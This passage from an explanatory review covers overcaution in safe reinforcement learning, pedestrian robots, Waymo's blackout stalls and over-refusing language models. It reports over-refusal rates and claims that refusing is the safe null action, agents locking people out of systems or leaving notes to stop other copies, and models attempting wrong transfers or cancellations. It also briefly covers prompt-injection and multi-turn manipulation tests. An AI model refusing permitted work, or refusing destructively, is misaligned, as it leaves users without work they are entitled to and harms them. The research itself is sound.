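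CSPO was still too cautious on one task. With HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, it earned a reward of 2,008 and used only 15.5 of its risk allowance of 25. FOCOPS earned 2,871, which is 43% more, and used 20.3, still within the risk the designers accepted.

The theory behind CSPO doesn't cover a limit of zero. It requires that some policy keep its cost below the limit by a definite margin, and no policy can have a cost below zero. Belouadah and colleagues also warn that their estimates of steepness may be noisy when violations are rare, which is what a very strict limit is meant to achieve.

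### A bonus that turns into a penalty

The bonus for staying below the limit that Hazra and colleagues proposed is half of a single function. Their algorithm, Incrementally Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization (IP3O), subtracts η × f(x) from the agent's objective, where x is cost minus the limit and

f(x) = x if x ≥ 0, and α(exp(x/α) − 1) if x < 0

Above the limit, this is an ordinary penalty. Below it, f is negative, so the agent receives a bonus that grows to at most ηα. The two halves have the same slope where they meet, so the pressure to reduce cost fades as the agent moves below the limit. P3O's penalty instead switches on abruptly at the limit, which can make training unstable there.

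The bonus has the drawback of keeping the agent some distance below the cost limit. Suppose η = 20, as in the experiments, and each extra unit of cost brings one extra unit of reward. The agent stops increasing its cost when the reward gained equals the bonus lost, which is α × ln 20, or about 3α, below the limit. The margin is 0.3 units for α = 0.1, 1.5 for α = 0.5 and 3 for α = 1. These margins are small compared with a limit of 25 but would be large compared with a limit of 4. The example also contradicts a theorem in the paper, which states that a large enough η leaves the best policy unchanged. Elsewhere, Hazra and colleagues accept that the bonus limits the reward the agent can earn.

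Their experiments, which varied α on two running tasks with a limit of 25, show the same pattern. With α = 0.1, the agents earned more reward but often broke the limit. With α = 0.5, they met the constraint best and still earned a reasonable reward, and larger values did not significantly improve safety further. On a separate benchmark, Bullet Safety Gym, IP3O with α = 1 had the best compliance of the methods tested but earned slightly less reward. IP3O therefore gives designers a fairly clear control over caution, but they still have to tune α for each family of tasks.

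### Starting from a cautious policy

SB-TRPO, CSPO and IP3O all learn from scratch and violate the constraints many times during training. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* starts from a policy that is already safe but earns little reward, perhaps one trained in an imperfect simulator or on previously recorded data. Its algorithm, SOOPER, improves that policy without violating the constraint during training.

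SOOPER switches to the cautious policy when the cost so far plus a pessimistic forecast of future cost reaches or exceeds the limit. The forecast assumes that the agent takes its next action and then follows the cautious policy. With a limit of 25 and a cost so far of 10, the agent continues if the forecast is 12 and switches if it is 16. The forecast includes an added cost for uncertainty, measured by how much the predictions of several learned models of the world differ.

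A rule like this could make the agent permanently too cautious, so SOOPER trains its new policy in a learned simulation where each run stops when the cautious policy would take over. The agent then receives, as its reward, a low estimate of what the cautious policy would have earned from there. In earlier methods, the designer chose this reward. If it was set far too low, the agent would learn to avoid takeovers almost regardless of how much its task performance suffered. SOOPER also rewards the agent for visiting places where its models' predictions differ. As the models improve, the forecasts become less pessimistic and the cautious policy takes over less often.

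One test used a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres while choosing 60 actions a second. The cautious policy came from a simulator. After training on the real car, SOOPER earned about twice as much reward as that policy and satisfied the constraint throughout, across five random seeds. In simulation, SOOPER met the constraint on all five tasks where the initial policy had trained under slightly wrong physics.

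In another test, the researchers trained a policy on offline data, two million recorded steps from Point Goal, without letting it act in the environment. The policy met the constraint and earned some reward. SOOPER then improved it through practice, staying safe and earning more than the other methods tested. In this task, recorded data alone was enough to avoid complete inactivity, but not to find the best safe policy.

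SOOPER needs a safe policy to start from, and its forecasts can still be too pessimistic. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, from an overlapping group of researchers, argues that methods of this kind often tighten the constraint too much. It samples several possible models of the world and requires the policy to be safe in all of them, instead of adding a penalty for uncertainty. If each sampled model had a 1% chance of being close enough to the truth, about 300 samples would give a 95% chance that at least one was. The theoretical number can be far larger, but the researchers found that many fewer samples were enough in practice.

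### Removing the conflict between reward and safety

A newer method, presented by Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, gets the best results so far on several Goal tasks. It trains the agent to predict a risk score between 0 and 1 that rises when its current behaviour is likely to lead to a violation later, so the agent gets feedback before it touches a hazard. When the direction that raises reward conflicts with the direction that lowers risk, the algorithm removes from each the part that opposes the other, then combines what remains in equal amounts. With exact estimates and small enough steps, every such update raises reward and lowers risk.

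In one test, a car approaches an obstacle and has to stop in time without braking more than necessary. The task is simple enough to calculate the best safe policy exactly, so performance can be compared with a known optimum, which isn't possible in the larger benchmarks. From 15 starting positions, the new method always stopped in time, and its penalty for braking effort and speed was on average 1.05% above the optimum. CPO also always stopped in time, but its penalty was 39.44% above the optimum. A much better policy was available at no extra risk, though this percentage doesn't show whether CPO braked too early or just clumsily. The three other algorithms tested failed to stop in time from at least one position.

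On the Goal tasks, the new method's advantage was large in some cases:

| Task | New method: return (violation rate) | CPO | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 23.7 (4.9%) | 22.4 (50.2%) | 6.8 (17.4%) |
| Car Goal | 28.6 (0.5%) | 12.7 (46.9%) | 7.8 (12.6%) |
| Doggo Goal | 25.1 (0.3%) | 25.7 (4.8%) | 18.2 (1.8%) |
| Racecar Goal | 13.9 (4.5%) | 17.7 (26.1%) | 0.6 (7.3%) |

If these results hold up, earlier methods gave up much more reward than safety required. But the new method also gave up reward on Racecar Goal, where another recent algorithm earned 15.2 with a violation rate of 6.6%. The violation rates may not measure the same thing as Wagner and colleagues' safety probability, so the two sets of results don't show which repair is safer.

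Comparisons between papers are unreliable even for the same algorithm. On Car Goal, CPO earned 12.7 in Hao and colleagues' experiments and 26.7 in Belouadah and colleagues'. Differences in settings can evidently change a score by more than many of the improvements these papers report.

### From simulated robots to real ones

Simulations are a good way to show that a training method can cause retreat, because researchers can repeat the same task millions of times, count every violation and change only the algorithm or the limit without hurting anyone. This evidence is enough reason for a designer to avoid giving CPO a zero limit and trusting the low violation count that results.

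Benchmark results are much less informative about how safe a real robot would be, because even a perfect score leaves a lot of room for accidents. Wagner and colleagues average their results over the last 50 runs of training, so repeating the training five times gives about 250 runs. If none of them has a violation, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a delivery robot that works 250 shifts a year would have violations in about three of them.

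The benchmarks also define every hazard in advance, so they can't reveal one that a designer forgot. The robots have no doors to lock or people to shut out, so these tests can detect inactivity and retreat but not most of the extreme measures described earlier. Ray and colleagues predicted in 2019 that researchers would be pushed to train agents in the real world because interactions between humans and AI are hard to simulate. SOOPER's race car is a step in that direction, but it had to avoid stationary tyres rather than people.

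Even the safest algorithms still hit hazards on the harder tasks, so Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards that operate after training, while the robot is at work.

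## Deciding what the agent does when it is unsure

A safeguard that runs while a robot works has to judge each action before the robot takes it, often without knowing how the surroundings will respond. One cautious rule is to judge each action by how it would turn out under the least favorable plausible account of how the world works. Like the worst-case critics used in training, this rule can stop an agent from acting at all.

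Suppose the delivery robot has three models of its corridor and scores each plan from 0 to 1:

| Model | Robot's belief in it | Value of the slow route | Value of staying on the charger |
|---|---|---|---|
| People notice the robot and step aside | 90% | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| People often fail to notice it | 8% | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| The floor is slippery and the robot can't brake | 2% | 0 | 0.1 |

The slow route is worth about 0.77 on average but 0 under its worst model, so a robot that judges plans by their worst case stays on its charger because of a model to which it assigns a 2% probability. Considering more models can lower a plan's worst-case value but never raise it. Active plans also tend to rely on more assumptions than doing nothing does, so with enough models, every active plan will look disastrous under at least one of them, and only the null action will remain acceptable.

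### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, limit which models count. Their agent starts with some belief in each of many models and updates those beliefs as it observes the world. At each step it does the following:

1. It ranks its models from most to least probable.
2. It keeps models from the top of the list until their combined probability exceeds a fixed share β.
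3. For each policy, it finds the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts.
4. It picks the policy whose lowest value is highest.

With β = 0.95, the delivery robot keeps only the first two models, which together have 98% of its belief, and takes the slow route. With β = 0.99, it keeps all three and stays on the charger.

The way out of this paralysis is a mentor, which is a person or a known safe policy that can act in the agent's place. To decide whether to hand over, the agent draws one model of the world and one guess about the mentor's policy, each at random in proportion to its beliefs. It then calculates X, the value of the mentor's policy in that world. If Y is the worst-case value of the agent's own best policy and Z is a random positive number, the agent defers when

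X > Y + Z, or when Y = 0.

The agent is therefore more likely to defer when the mentor seems able to achieve much more than the agent can safely achieve alone. Suppose the robot with β = 0.99 is sure that its mentor would take the slow route, and Z is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. If the robot draws the first model, X exceeds Y by 0.7, so it defers with probability 0.35. Over all three models, it defers about 34% of the time.

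When it does, the mentor drives the route and the robot watches. If the slippery-floor model predicts a skid on nine trips out of ten and the others predict none, one trip without a skid cuts the robot's belief in that model from 2% to 0.2%. The first two models then make up more than 99% of its belief, so the robot drops the third and starts making deliveries itself.

### What the guarantee costs

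Cohen and Hutter's main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. Let E be any such event that a program in a chosen complexity class can recognize. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time, at any point in its life, is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w

where w is the agent's initial belief in one particular model. That model matches the real world exactly until E happens, and then predicts zero reward forever.

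The true model and the gloomy model make identical predictions until E happens, so no earlier observation can favour the true one. If β is high enough, the gloomy model therefore stays among the models the agent uses to compute worst-case values, and any policy that immediately causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent chooses another policy, or defers to the mentor if every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

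The designer never has to describe the disaster, an advantage over the cost functions and limits discussed so far. But β may have to be extremely close to 1. If w is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.99999, while β = 0.99 gives a negative bound, which guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter suggest that a long initial period under the mentor's control would help by raising the agent's belief in the true model.

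The theorem also covers harmless actions that have never been tried. Going through a newly built door is as unprecedented as starting a fire, so a sufficiently pessimistic robot leaves both to its mentor. Once the mentor has used the door and rewards continue, the robot can rule out the model in which using the door stops the rewards. If the mentor never uses the door, the robot probably never will either.

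An agent this cautious can still perform well. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring falls toward zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between rewards of 1 and 1/2, and the agent learns to choose the larger reward more than half the time.

These results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to get close to it. They assume the true world is among the agent's models, and the calculation is intractable when the set of models is rich. The mentor also has to be trustworthy and available whenever the agent defers.

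### Guardrails that block risky actions

A guardrail is a separate check that can work with any agent. It estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold C.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to consulting a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A majority vote may overrule that member. Following the member who predicts the most harm is safe, but it lets one implausible theory block everything. The paper's guardrail therefore ignores any theory whose probability is less than a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all more probable ones, and uses the highest estimate of harm among the rest. If α is less than δ times the initial probability of the true theory, the guardrail never underestimates the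 risk of any action, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The test was a game with ten options, each with its own random set of up to ten features. Each feature in an unknown subset added one point to an option's average reward, and the actual reward varied randomly around that average. Games lasted up to 25 turns but ended early if a reward exceeded a threshold, which counted as an explosion, or if the guardrail blocked every option.

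With α near 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it blocked little, explosions were frequent, and its risk estimates were usually too low for options that had a 50% chance of exploding.

Bengio and colleagues measured explosions and rewards, but not how often the guardrail blocked acceptable options. The rules of the game allow an estimate of that for the first turn. There are 1,024 possible subsets of features, all equally likely at the start, so a 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.00005. With α that low, the guardrail takes every theory into account, including the one in which every feature adds a point. The explosion threshold is about 4.1 points. With C = 0.1, the guardrail allows only options with two features or fewer, which are about 5% of all options, although about 53% have a risk below 10%. It therefore blocks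 roughly nine in ten acceptable options. In about 57% of games it blocks all ten options, and the game ends before the agent acts.

That rate should fall as the agent learns which features add points, but it can learn only from the options it may try. Raising C allows more options but also more risk. Even when the guardrail used the true probabilities, there were many explosions with C = 0.1, because an agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% risk, has a 93% chance of at least one explosion. Bengio and his co-authors list how to limit overcaution as an open problem, and they too suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

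### The freezing robot problem

Robots that move among people have long had a similar difficulty. A robot predicts where each pedestrian might go and looks for a path that avoids all those places. In a crowd, it may find no such path and stop, even though a person could walk through easily. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem, which Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause analysed in 2010.

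One cause is that predictions become less certain the further ahead they go. Suppose a robot 0.6 metres wide is in a corridor 3 metres wide, and a person 0.5 metres wide is walking toward it down the middle. If the person's predicted sideways position can be off by 0.4 metres in either direction for each second ahead, the space sure to be clear on each side is 0.85 metres after one second but only 0.45 metres after two. A robot that would meet the person in two seconds is too wide for either space, so it has no acceptable path.

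*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) notes that a robot can freeze even if it predicts exactly where everyone will walk, because it doesn't expect people to cooperate. Suppose three people walk abreast down a corridor, evenly spaced, with 1.5 metres of free space in total. Each of the four gaps is less than 0.4 metres wide, so a robot that treats their paths as fixed can't get through. But people usually bunch up to let someone pass, so a robot that predicts how they will respond to its movements can start toward the gap it expects them to open.

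Someone may be looking at a phone and not move, so the robot should approach slowly enough to stop if the gap doesn't open. Its approach also shows people where it is heading, which a stationary robot can't do.

*Frozone* (2020) describes a way for a robot to avoid freezing without relying on pedestrians to cooperate. The robot predicts which pedestrians are likely to make it freeze, marks out the area where this would happen and steers around it in advance. The method is for moderately dense crowds, with up to one person per square metre. In denser crowds, according to the paper, it is difficult to completely avoid freezing without people's help.

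### A catalogue of robot "neuroses"

A robot can also stay still when it has a safe path. Howard (2025), in *The Irrational Machine*, describes 14 ways in which a robot's planning can defeat its purpose and calls them neuroses, by analogy with human behaviour. Three of them involve not moving:

- **Paralysis.** The robot keeps planning but never takes a step. Two routes may be almost equally good, and a small cost for setting off makes waiting look slightly better each time it plans.
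- **Hypervigilance.** The robot pauses to reconsider whenever two options are nearly tied, and tiny changes in its estimates keep them nearly tied.
- **Exploration paralysis.** The robot moves around inside the area it has mapped but never enters unmapped space, even when its goal is there. The usual cause is a penalty for uncertainty that outweighs the benefit of finding out more.

For ordinary paralysis, Howard proposes a penalty for standing still that grows until the robot moves. If the penalty for setting off is initially 3 units higher than the penalty for waiting, and the waiting penalty grows by 0.1 units a second, the robot leaves after 30 seconds. It then commits to several steps before reconsidering, unless it detects a safety problem, finds a much better plan or observes something new. For hypervigilance, he proposes allowing the robot a limited number of pauses.

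Remedies for exploration paralysis include a reward for gathering information, a time limit after which the robot takes the best safe step into unmapped space, and a lower uncertainty penalty in regions that have proved low-risk. Only the lower uncertainty penalty responds to evidence about danger. A penalty for waiting grows whether or not the unmapped area is safe, so it needs a separate safety check. It also can't help a freezing robot, whose safety check has rejected every step.

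Howard didn't test these remedies. His only simulation shows a different problem, in which an agent avoids places where it once found bad food. This resembles the self-confirming avoidance described earlier. In one run, the agent took 12 moves to reach its target when a 10-move route was available.

Some robots already use simple versions of these ideas. *VL-Explore* (2025) describes a robot that flags itself as trapped if it travels less than 0.2 metres in five seconds. It can also turn in a full circle to find the most passable direction. When a robot is unsure and has room to turn, looking around is a good first response because it carries almost no risk and may resolve the doubt.

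### Robotaxis halted in traffic

The San Francisco power cut of December 2025, described at the start, shows how much harm stopping can do. Waymo (2026) described it in detail in answers to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service. The company had 829 cars operating in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They had few problems until about 5 p.m., when confirmation requests backed up and some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for an answer. At about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended its service and began parking cars or recalling them to depots.

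Waymo counted 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the commission's definition of needing outside help, totaling at least 53 hours. In more than 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. Some stops were caused by things like congestion and erratic drivers, so the count overstates how often cars waited for permission to cross.

SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, gives a more critical account in its report of a public hearing in March 2026. At least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which had caused the power cut. People had to retrieve cars at least 63 times, which fits Waymo's percentage. SFCTA also states that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure is probably the number of stops, not cars, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area.

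Waymo told the commission in January that stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The number may be small, but a 40-minute delay to an ambulance can be as serious as a collision, and a cost function that counted only collisions would have recorded no harm from such a delay.

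Asking for help failed because so many cars asked at once. Suppose ten remote workers can each answer two requests a minute. At ten requests a minute, no car waits long. At 40 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute, and after 15 minutes a new request has a 15-minute wait. Cohen and Hutter's agent doesn't have this problem, because its mentor always acts at once. Their proof that an agent asks less and less also covers only one agent with one mentor, whereas in a power cut a whole fleet of cars faces the same new question at the same time.

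Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, points out that some stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is hard if the system treats each car as independent. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests.

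### Stop, retreat, ask or continue slowly

The power cut involved all four of the main fallbacks, since cars stopped, asked for help, drove on and finally pulled over or returned to depots. Each suits different conditions:

| Fallback | Works best when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The main danger is the robot's own movement | Other people need the space, or traffic is approaching fast |
| Retreat | A safe place is close and the way there is familiar | The way is blocked, or the robot never resumes its task |
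| Ask | A person knows more and can answer in time | Many agents ask at once, or the connection fails |
| Continue slowly | The robot can see danger in time to stop, and moving gives it more information | The robot misreads the scene, or entering the area is itself harmful |

How long an agent should wait for an answer depends on the harm it does by waiting. Suppose a car blocking a junction does one unit of harm a minute, and a person's advice would reduce the expected harm from crossing from five units to one. It is then worth waiting up to four minutes for the advice. If the expected wait is 15 minutes, the car shouldn't stay in the junction until someone answers. It could cross cautiously at once or, if crossing is too risky, pull over before asking. If an ambulance is behind the car, even a one-minute wait may be too long.

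Continuing can be the wrong choice too. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. The order followed incidents in which cars had driven through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the department called the cars an "imminent hazard". If a car doesn't recognize a construction zone, nothing triggers its fallback of slowing down or asking.

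Regulators may also affect which mistake a company prefers to risk. The Public Utilities Commission questioned Waymo about the stopped cars but approved a large expansion of its service in August 2026, according to *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (Sinkewicz, 2026). A different agency imposed a ban over the cars that drove where they shouldn't have. If companies expect this difference to continue, they have a reason to make their cars stop too readily. But two decisions by separate agencies are weak evidence of a pattern.

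A reasonable plan would be for the delivery robot to slow down and look around as soon as it is unsure. If a path passes its safety check, it should continue at a speed from which it can stop. Otherwise it should move to the side of the corridor, or back the way it came, and ask for help from there. It should stop where it is only if every movement is more dangerous than standing still, and then tell a person that it is blocking the way. The designer also has to decide what the robot does if nobody answers, since it can wait all night in an alcove but not across a fire exit.

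## Language models that refuse or do nothing

Language models usually refuse when they are uncertain about a request. A refusal contains no dangerous instructions and changes nothing outside the conversation, so it is the model's null action and passes nearly any test that counts only harmful outputs.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a public safety ranking of AI models. It points out that a model that refused everything would rank first if the score counted only refusals of harmful requests. The score therefore also includes how often a model answers harmless requests of the same kinds, though refusals of harmful requests carry more weight.

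A model can get a good safety score largely by refusing requests. *UniSAFE* (2026) tested models that handle both text and images. GPT-5 had a higher rate of harmless results than Gemini 2.5 on every task, but most of those results were refusals. The test requests were unsafe, so the refusals may all have been correct. However, a model that also refused harmless requests would have got the same score, and only a test that includes harmless requests can detect this over-refusal.

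### From evasive assistants to over-refusal tests

Over-refusal appeared as soon as developers trained assistants to be harmless. In 2022, Anthropic trained a chat assistant on human workers' ratings, which rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) reported that this assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. Anthropic then trained a model to explain its objections instead of evading the question.

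Researchers soon built tests for the problem. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page describes 450 prompts, which pair harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, with similar questions that are unsafe. The lab lists results for 81 models and marks the test as saturated. Its *OR-Bench* page describes a larger test, with about 80,000 prompts. The lab's version detects refusals by looking for set phrases, so it would miss unhelpful answers that don't use them.

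Refusal rates now depend heavily on the subject. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 0.23% of benign requests, and Anthropic reports that the later Opus 5 has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. But in *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests models on questions about biological research, Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign questions 91.7% of the time under the standard framing. The test had only 12 benign questions, each asked five times, so this rate is imprecise, but it is still far higher than in Anthropic's tests. DeepSeek R1 refused nothing under the same framing, including the borderline questions. Under a different framing, it refused 31.1% of the prompts, and Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate rose from 0.6% to 86.7%.

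*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on harmful and benign instructions for a care robot. The models refused 11.9% of the benign instructions on average, but Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%. Models that violated safety rules less often did not refuse benign instructions more often, so most of the safer models were not simply refusing everything.

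### Harmlessness as a constraint

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied the constrained decision problem to language models. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's comparisons of its replies. The researchers asked people to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harmlessness judgments. The cost model scores harmful replies above zero and harmless ones below zero. The researchers then trained the language model on both scores, with an adjustable weight on the penalty for harm.

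To see how this can produce refusals, suppose someone asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* uses this example because the person could be preparing a holiday display or building explosives. Here are three possible replies, with invented scores:

| Reply | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full technical details | 5 | 2 |
| General explanation with safety advice | 4 | −1 |
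| Refusal | 0 | −3 |

If every reply must have a cost of zero or less, the general explanation is best. If a penalty with weight λ replaces this limit, the three replies score 5 − 2λ, 4 + λ and 3λ, so the general explanation wins only while λ is between 1/3 and 2. Above 2, the model refuses, because the penalty raises the refusal's score for being safer than the limit requires. If the limit applies only to average cost, a very safe refusal of one request can offset a harmful reply to another.

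Training on examples of refusals can make a model much worse at ordinary tasks. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 18,749 examples that mixed refusals of harmful requests with ordinary tool use. The model then safely handled 91% of harmful requests that opened a conversation, up from 44%. But its accuracy on ordinary multi-step tasks fell from 64% to 17%, because it largely stopped using its tools. The training data's creators had reported little loss of usefulness, but on an easier test.

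### Rewarding the right refusals

Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, tried to penalize needless refusal directly. Their method, MOSAIC, works as follows:

1. At each step, the agent makes a plan and can write out a safety check. It then uses a tool, gives its answer or calls a special refusal tool that ends the task.
2. The agent attempts each training task four times.
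3. Another language model compares every pair of attempts. Its instructions are to favour immediate refusal of harmful tasks, to penalize refusal of benign ones and to prefer helping in borderline cases.
4. Each attempt earns one point for every comparison it wins and half a point for a tie. The program adds points for correct formatting and subtracts a penalty for long-winded turns.

The table shows refusal rates before and after training, on harmful tasks and on benign tasks of similar difficulty:

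| Model | Benign tasks refused | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 43% → 19% | 94% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13% → 15% | 74% → 87% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13% → 23% | 86% → 89% |
| Qwen3-30B | 34% → 39% | 98% → 98% |

Needless refusals fell by more than half in Phi-4, which had been the most cautious model, but rose in the other three. Phi-4 also became less safe. It followed malicious instructions planted in the user's prompt 28% of the time, up from 19%, and those hidden in tool results 39% of the time, up from 28%. These figures come from one training run per model. Repeated runs with Qwen2.5-7B varied widely, so its two-point rise in needless refusals may be due to chance.

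One of the training examples suggests why the penalty did not work better. A user asked for a summary of research on sound therapy. The best attempt found and read a research file and earned 2.5 of 3 points. An attempt that refused earned 2, and two that answered from memory earned 1 and 0.5. The judge had instructions to penalize refusals of benign tasks, but it still scored the refusal higher than the answers without evidence.

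### Knowing when not to act

An agent that books flights or moves money sometimes has to stop even when nobody has asked for anything harmful. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. In one version of each task, the agent has everything it needs and should act. The other version changes one detail so that the agent should refuse or ask a question. For example, the agent must confirm that a document is the approved 2024 version before writing a briefing, but an official register lists the 2025 version as the approved one.

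An agent passes a pair only if it gets both versions right, so always acting and always refusing both score zero. An agent that acted at random with probability p would pass p(1 − p) of the pairs on average, which is at most 25%.

The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the tasks correctly when they should have acted but 59.1% when they should have stopped. Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better when it should have stopped (79.0%) than when it should have acted (76.5%).

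This gap overstates how readily the agents acted. In 17.8% of the runs where an agent should have stopped, it took no harmful action but also didn't refuse or ask for clarification. Liu and colleagues count these runs as failures, which is reasonable because the user doesn't learn what went wrong. The agents wrongly went ahead in about 22% of runs, not far above the 19% of tasks on which they failed to act correctly. Some of these failures to act correctly may reflect a lack of skill rather than caution.

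More information would not have prevented many of the unsafe actions. When the problem became apparent during the task, 74% of the failures happened after the agent had seen the warning sign. The agents were also no better at stopping when a task involved changing something than when it only involved reporting information. Three models tried to send $5 million and failed only because the simulated account lacked the funds.

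Stopping too late can be worse than either finishing or refusing at the start. Seven models cancelled a traveller's flight before they noticed that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Agents can also take extreme measures when they refuse. The forum writer hadad, in *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (2026), describes reports of agents that locked people out of their own systems or left notes to stop other copies of the agent from finishing a task. As with locking the corridor, the agent prevents one harm by causing another that its rules don't cover. hadad argues that an agent should just stop and tell the user, and leave further action, such as banning an account, to the company that runs it.

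### Refusal in long tasks

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in longer conversations, averaging 14.7 turns, in which some users try to talk the agent into breaking a rule. A user might ask for a summary of a sales report, then for individual customers' records, and then claim that a manager has approved sending them outside the company. The same request can be allowed at one point and forbidden later, for instance because an approval has expired.

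The benchmark has 35 scenarios and 22 types of attack. Each run ends in one of five outcomes: safe completion, correct refusal, unsafe completion, over-refusal, or no clear result because of a technical failure. These are preliminary results for seven of the 13 models:

| Model | Unsafe completion | Over-refusal | Benign tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% | 7% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 17% | 72% |
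| Llama-3.3-70B | 7% | 10% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12% | 11% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 16% | 84% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 30% | 69% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 58% | 33% | 61% |

The last two columns can't be shares of the same set of runs, because Llama's figures add up to 107%.

Models that acted unsafely more often also tended to refuse more permitted requests. Mistral Large 3 did both most often, so making it more cautious or less cautious would fix only one of its problems. It mainly needs to get better at telling permitted requests from forbidden ones.

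Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest case of too much caution. Asif and colleagues also gave the models permitted versions of the adversarial tasks, matched as closely as possible. Opus 4.6 completed 74% of these and Llama-3.3-70B completed 98%, yet Opus 4.6's unsafe completion rate was only three points lower than Llama's. Whether that reduction justifies completing fewer permitted tasks depends on how much harm an unsafe completion would do.

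Five of the 13 models had a higher rate of over-refusal than of unsafe completion: Opus 4.6, Llama-3.3-70B and the three versions of GPT-5.6. The other eight had a higher rate of unsafe completion. Together with the results on stopping, this suggests that whether models are too cautious or too compliant depends on the request. Most models go ahead too readily when a request is merely vague or contradictory. Gupta's *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models* found the same with 400 unclear, contradictory or nonsensical prompts, to which four models gave substantive answers between 58.0% and 98.8% of the time. Some of the safest models refuse too much when a request sounds dangerous or a user is pushing against a rule. None of these studies includes the strongest models available in December 2026.

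### How earlier refusals encourage later ones

A model's caution also depends on what has already happened in the conversation. Sun and colleagues filled the start of a conversation with harmful requests, each followed by a short refusal, and then gave the model ordinary tasks. The table shows how many of these ordinary tasks the models refused:

| Model | No earlier refusals | 5 earlier refusals | 20 earlier refusals |
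|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 9.2% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.6% | 9.2% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0% | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma4-4B | 15.7% | 20.4% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

The effect was strong in the Llama models and almost absent in Qwen3-30B. The refusals did not make every model safer. On AgentHarm, a separate test of harmful requests, Qwen3-30B's rate of safe behaviour fell from 63% to 22% after 20 refusals.

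The researchers had written these refusals in advance, so the experiment doesn't show that a model's own refusals have the same effect. Gupta's study offers some evidence that they can. Claude Haiku 4.5 at first produced a cascade of refusals on ambiguous prompts, which Gupta traced to running the prompts one after another in the same session. This pattern resembles the behavior of the evasive assistant of 2022. Any agent that works through a long list of tasks in one conversation faces the same risk, since one justified refusal might lead to several needless ones.

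Ordinary tasks had a better effect. After an agent completed 20 harmless tasks, the share of harmful requests it handled safely rose by 9 to 52 percentage points, depending on the model, and on average it used its tools as accurately as before. Operators who want to clear refusals from an agent's history might therefore benefit from keeping the record of ordinary tasks.

### How developers state the trade-off

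OpenAI addresses over-refusal by giving the model options besides complying or refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) argues that a strict choice between the two works badly when the user's intent is unclear. Many questions about biology or cybersecurity have a safe general answer, but a detailed one could help someone do harm.

OpenAI therefore trains its models to be as helpful as possible within the limits of its safety policy, and judges the reply instead of guessing the user's intent. This is a constrained problem like the delivery robot's, and the general explanation of fireworks corresponds to the slow route. The company reports that GPT-5, which it trained this way, was safer and substantially more helpful than o3, an earlier model trained to refuse, and that its remaining failures were less severe.

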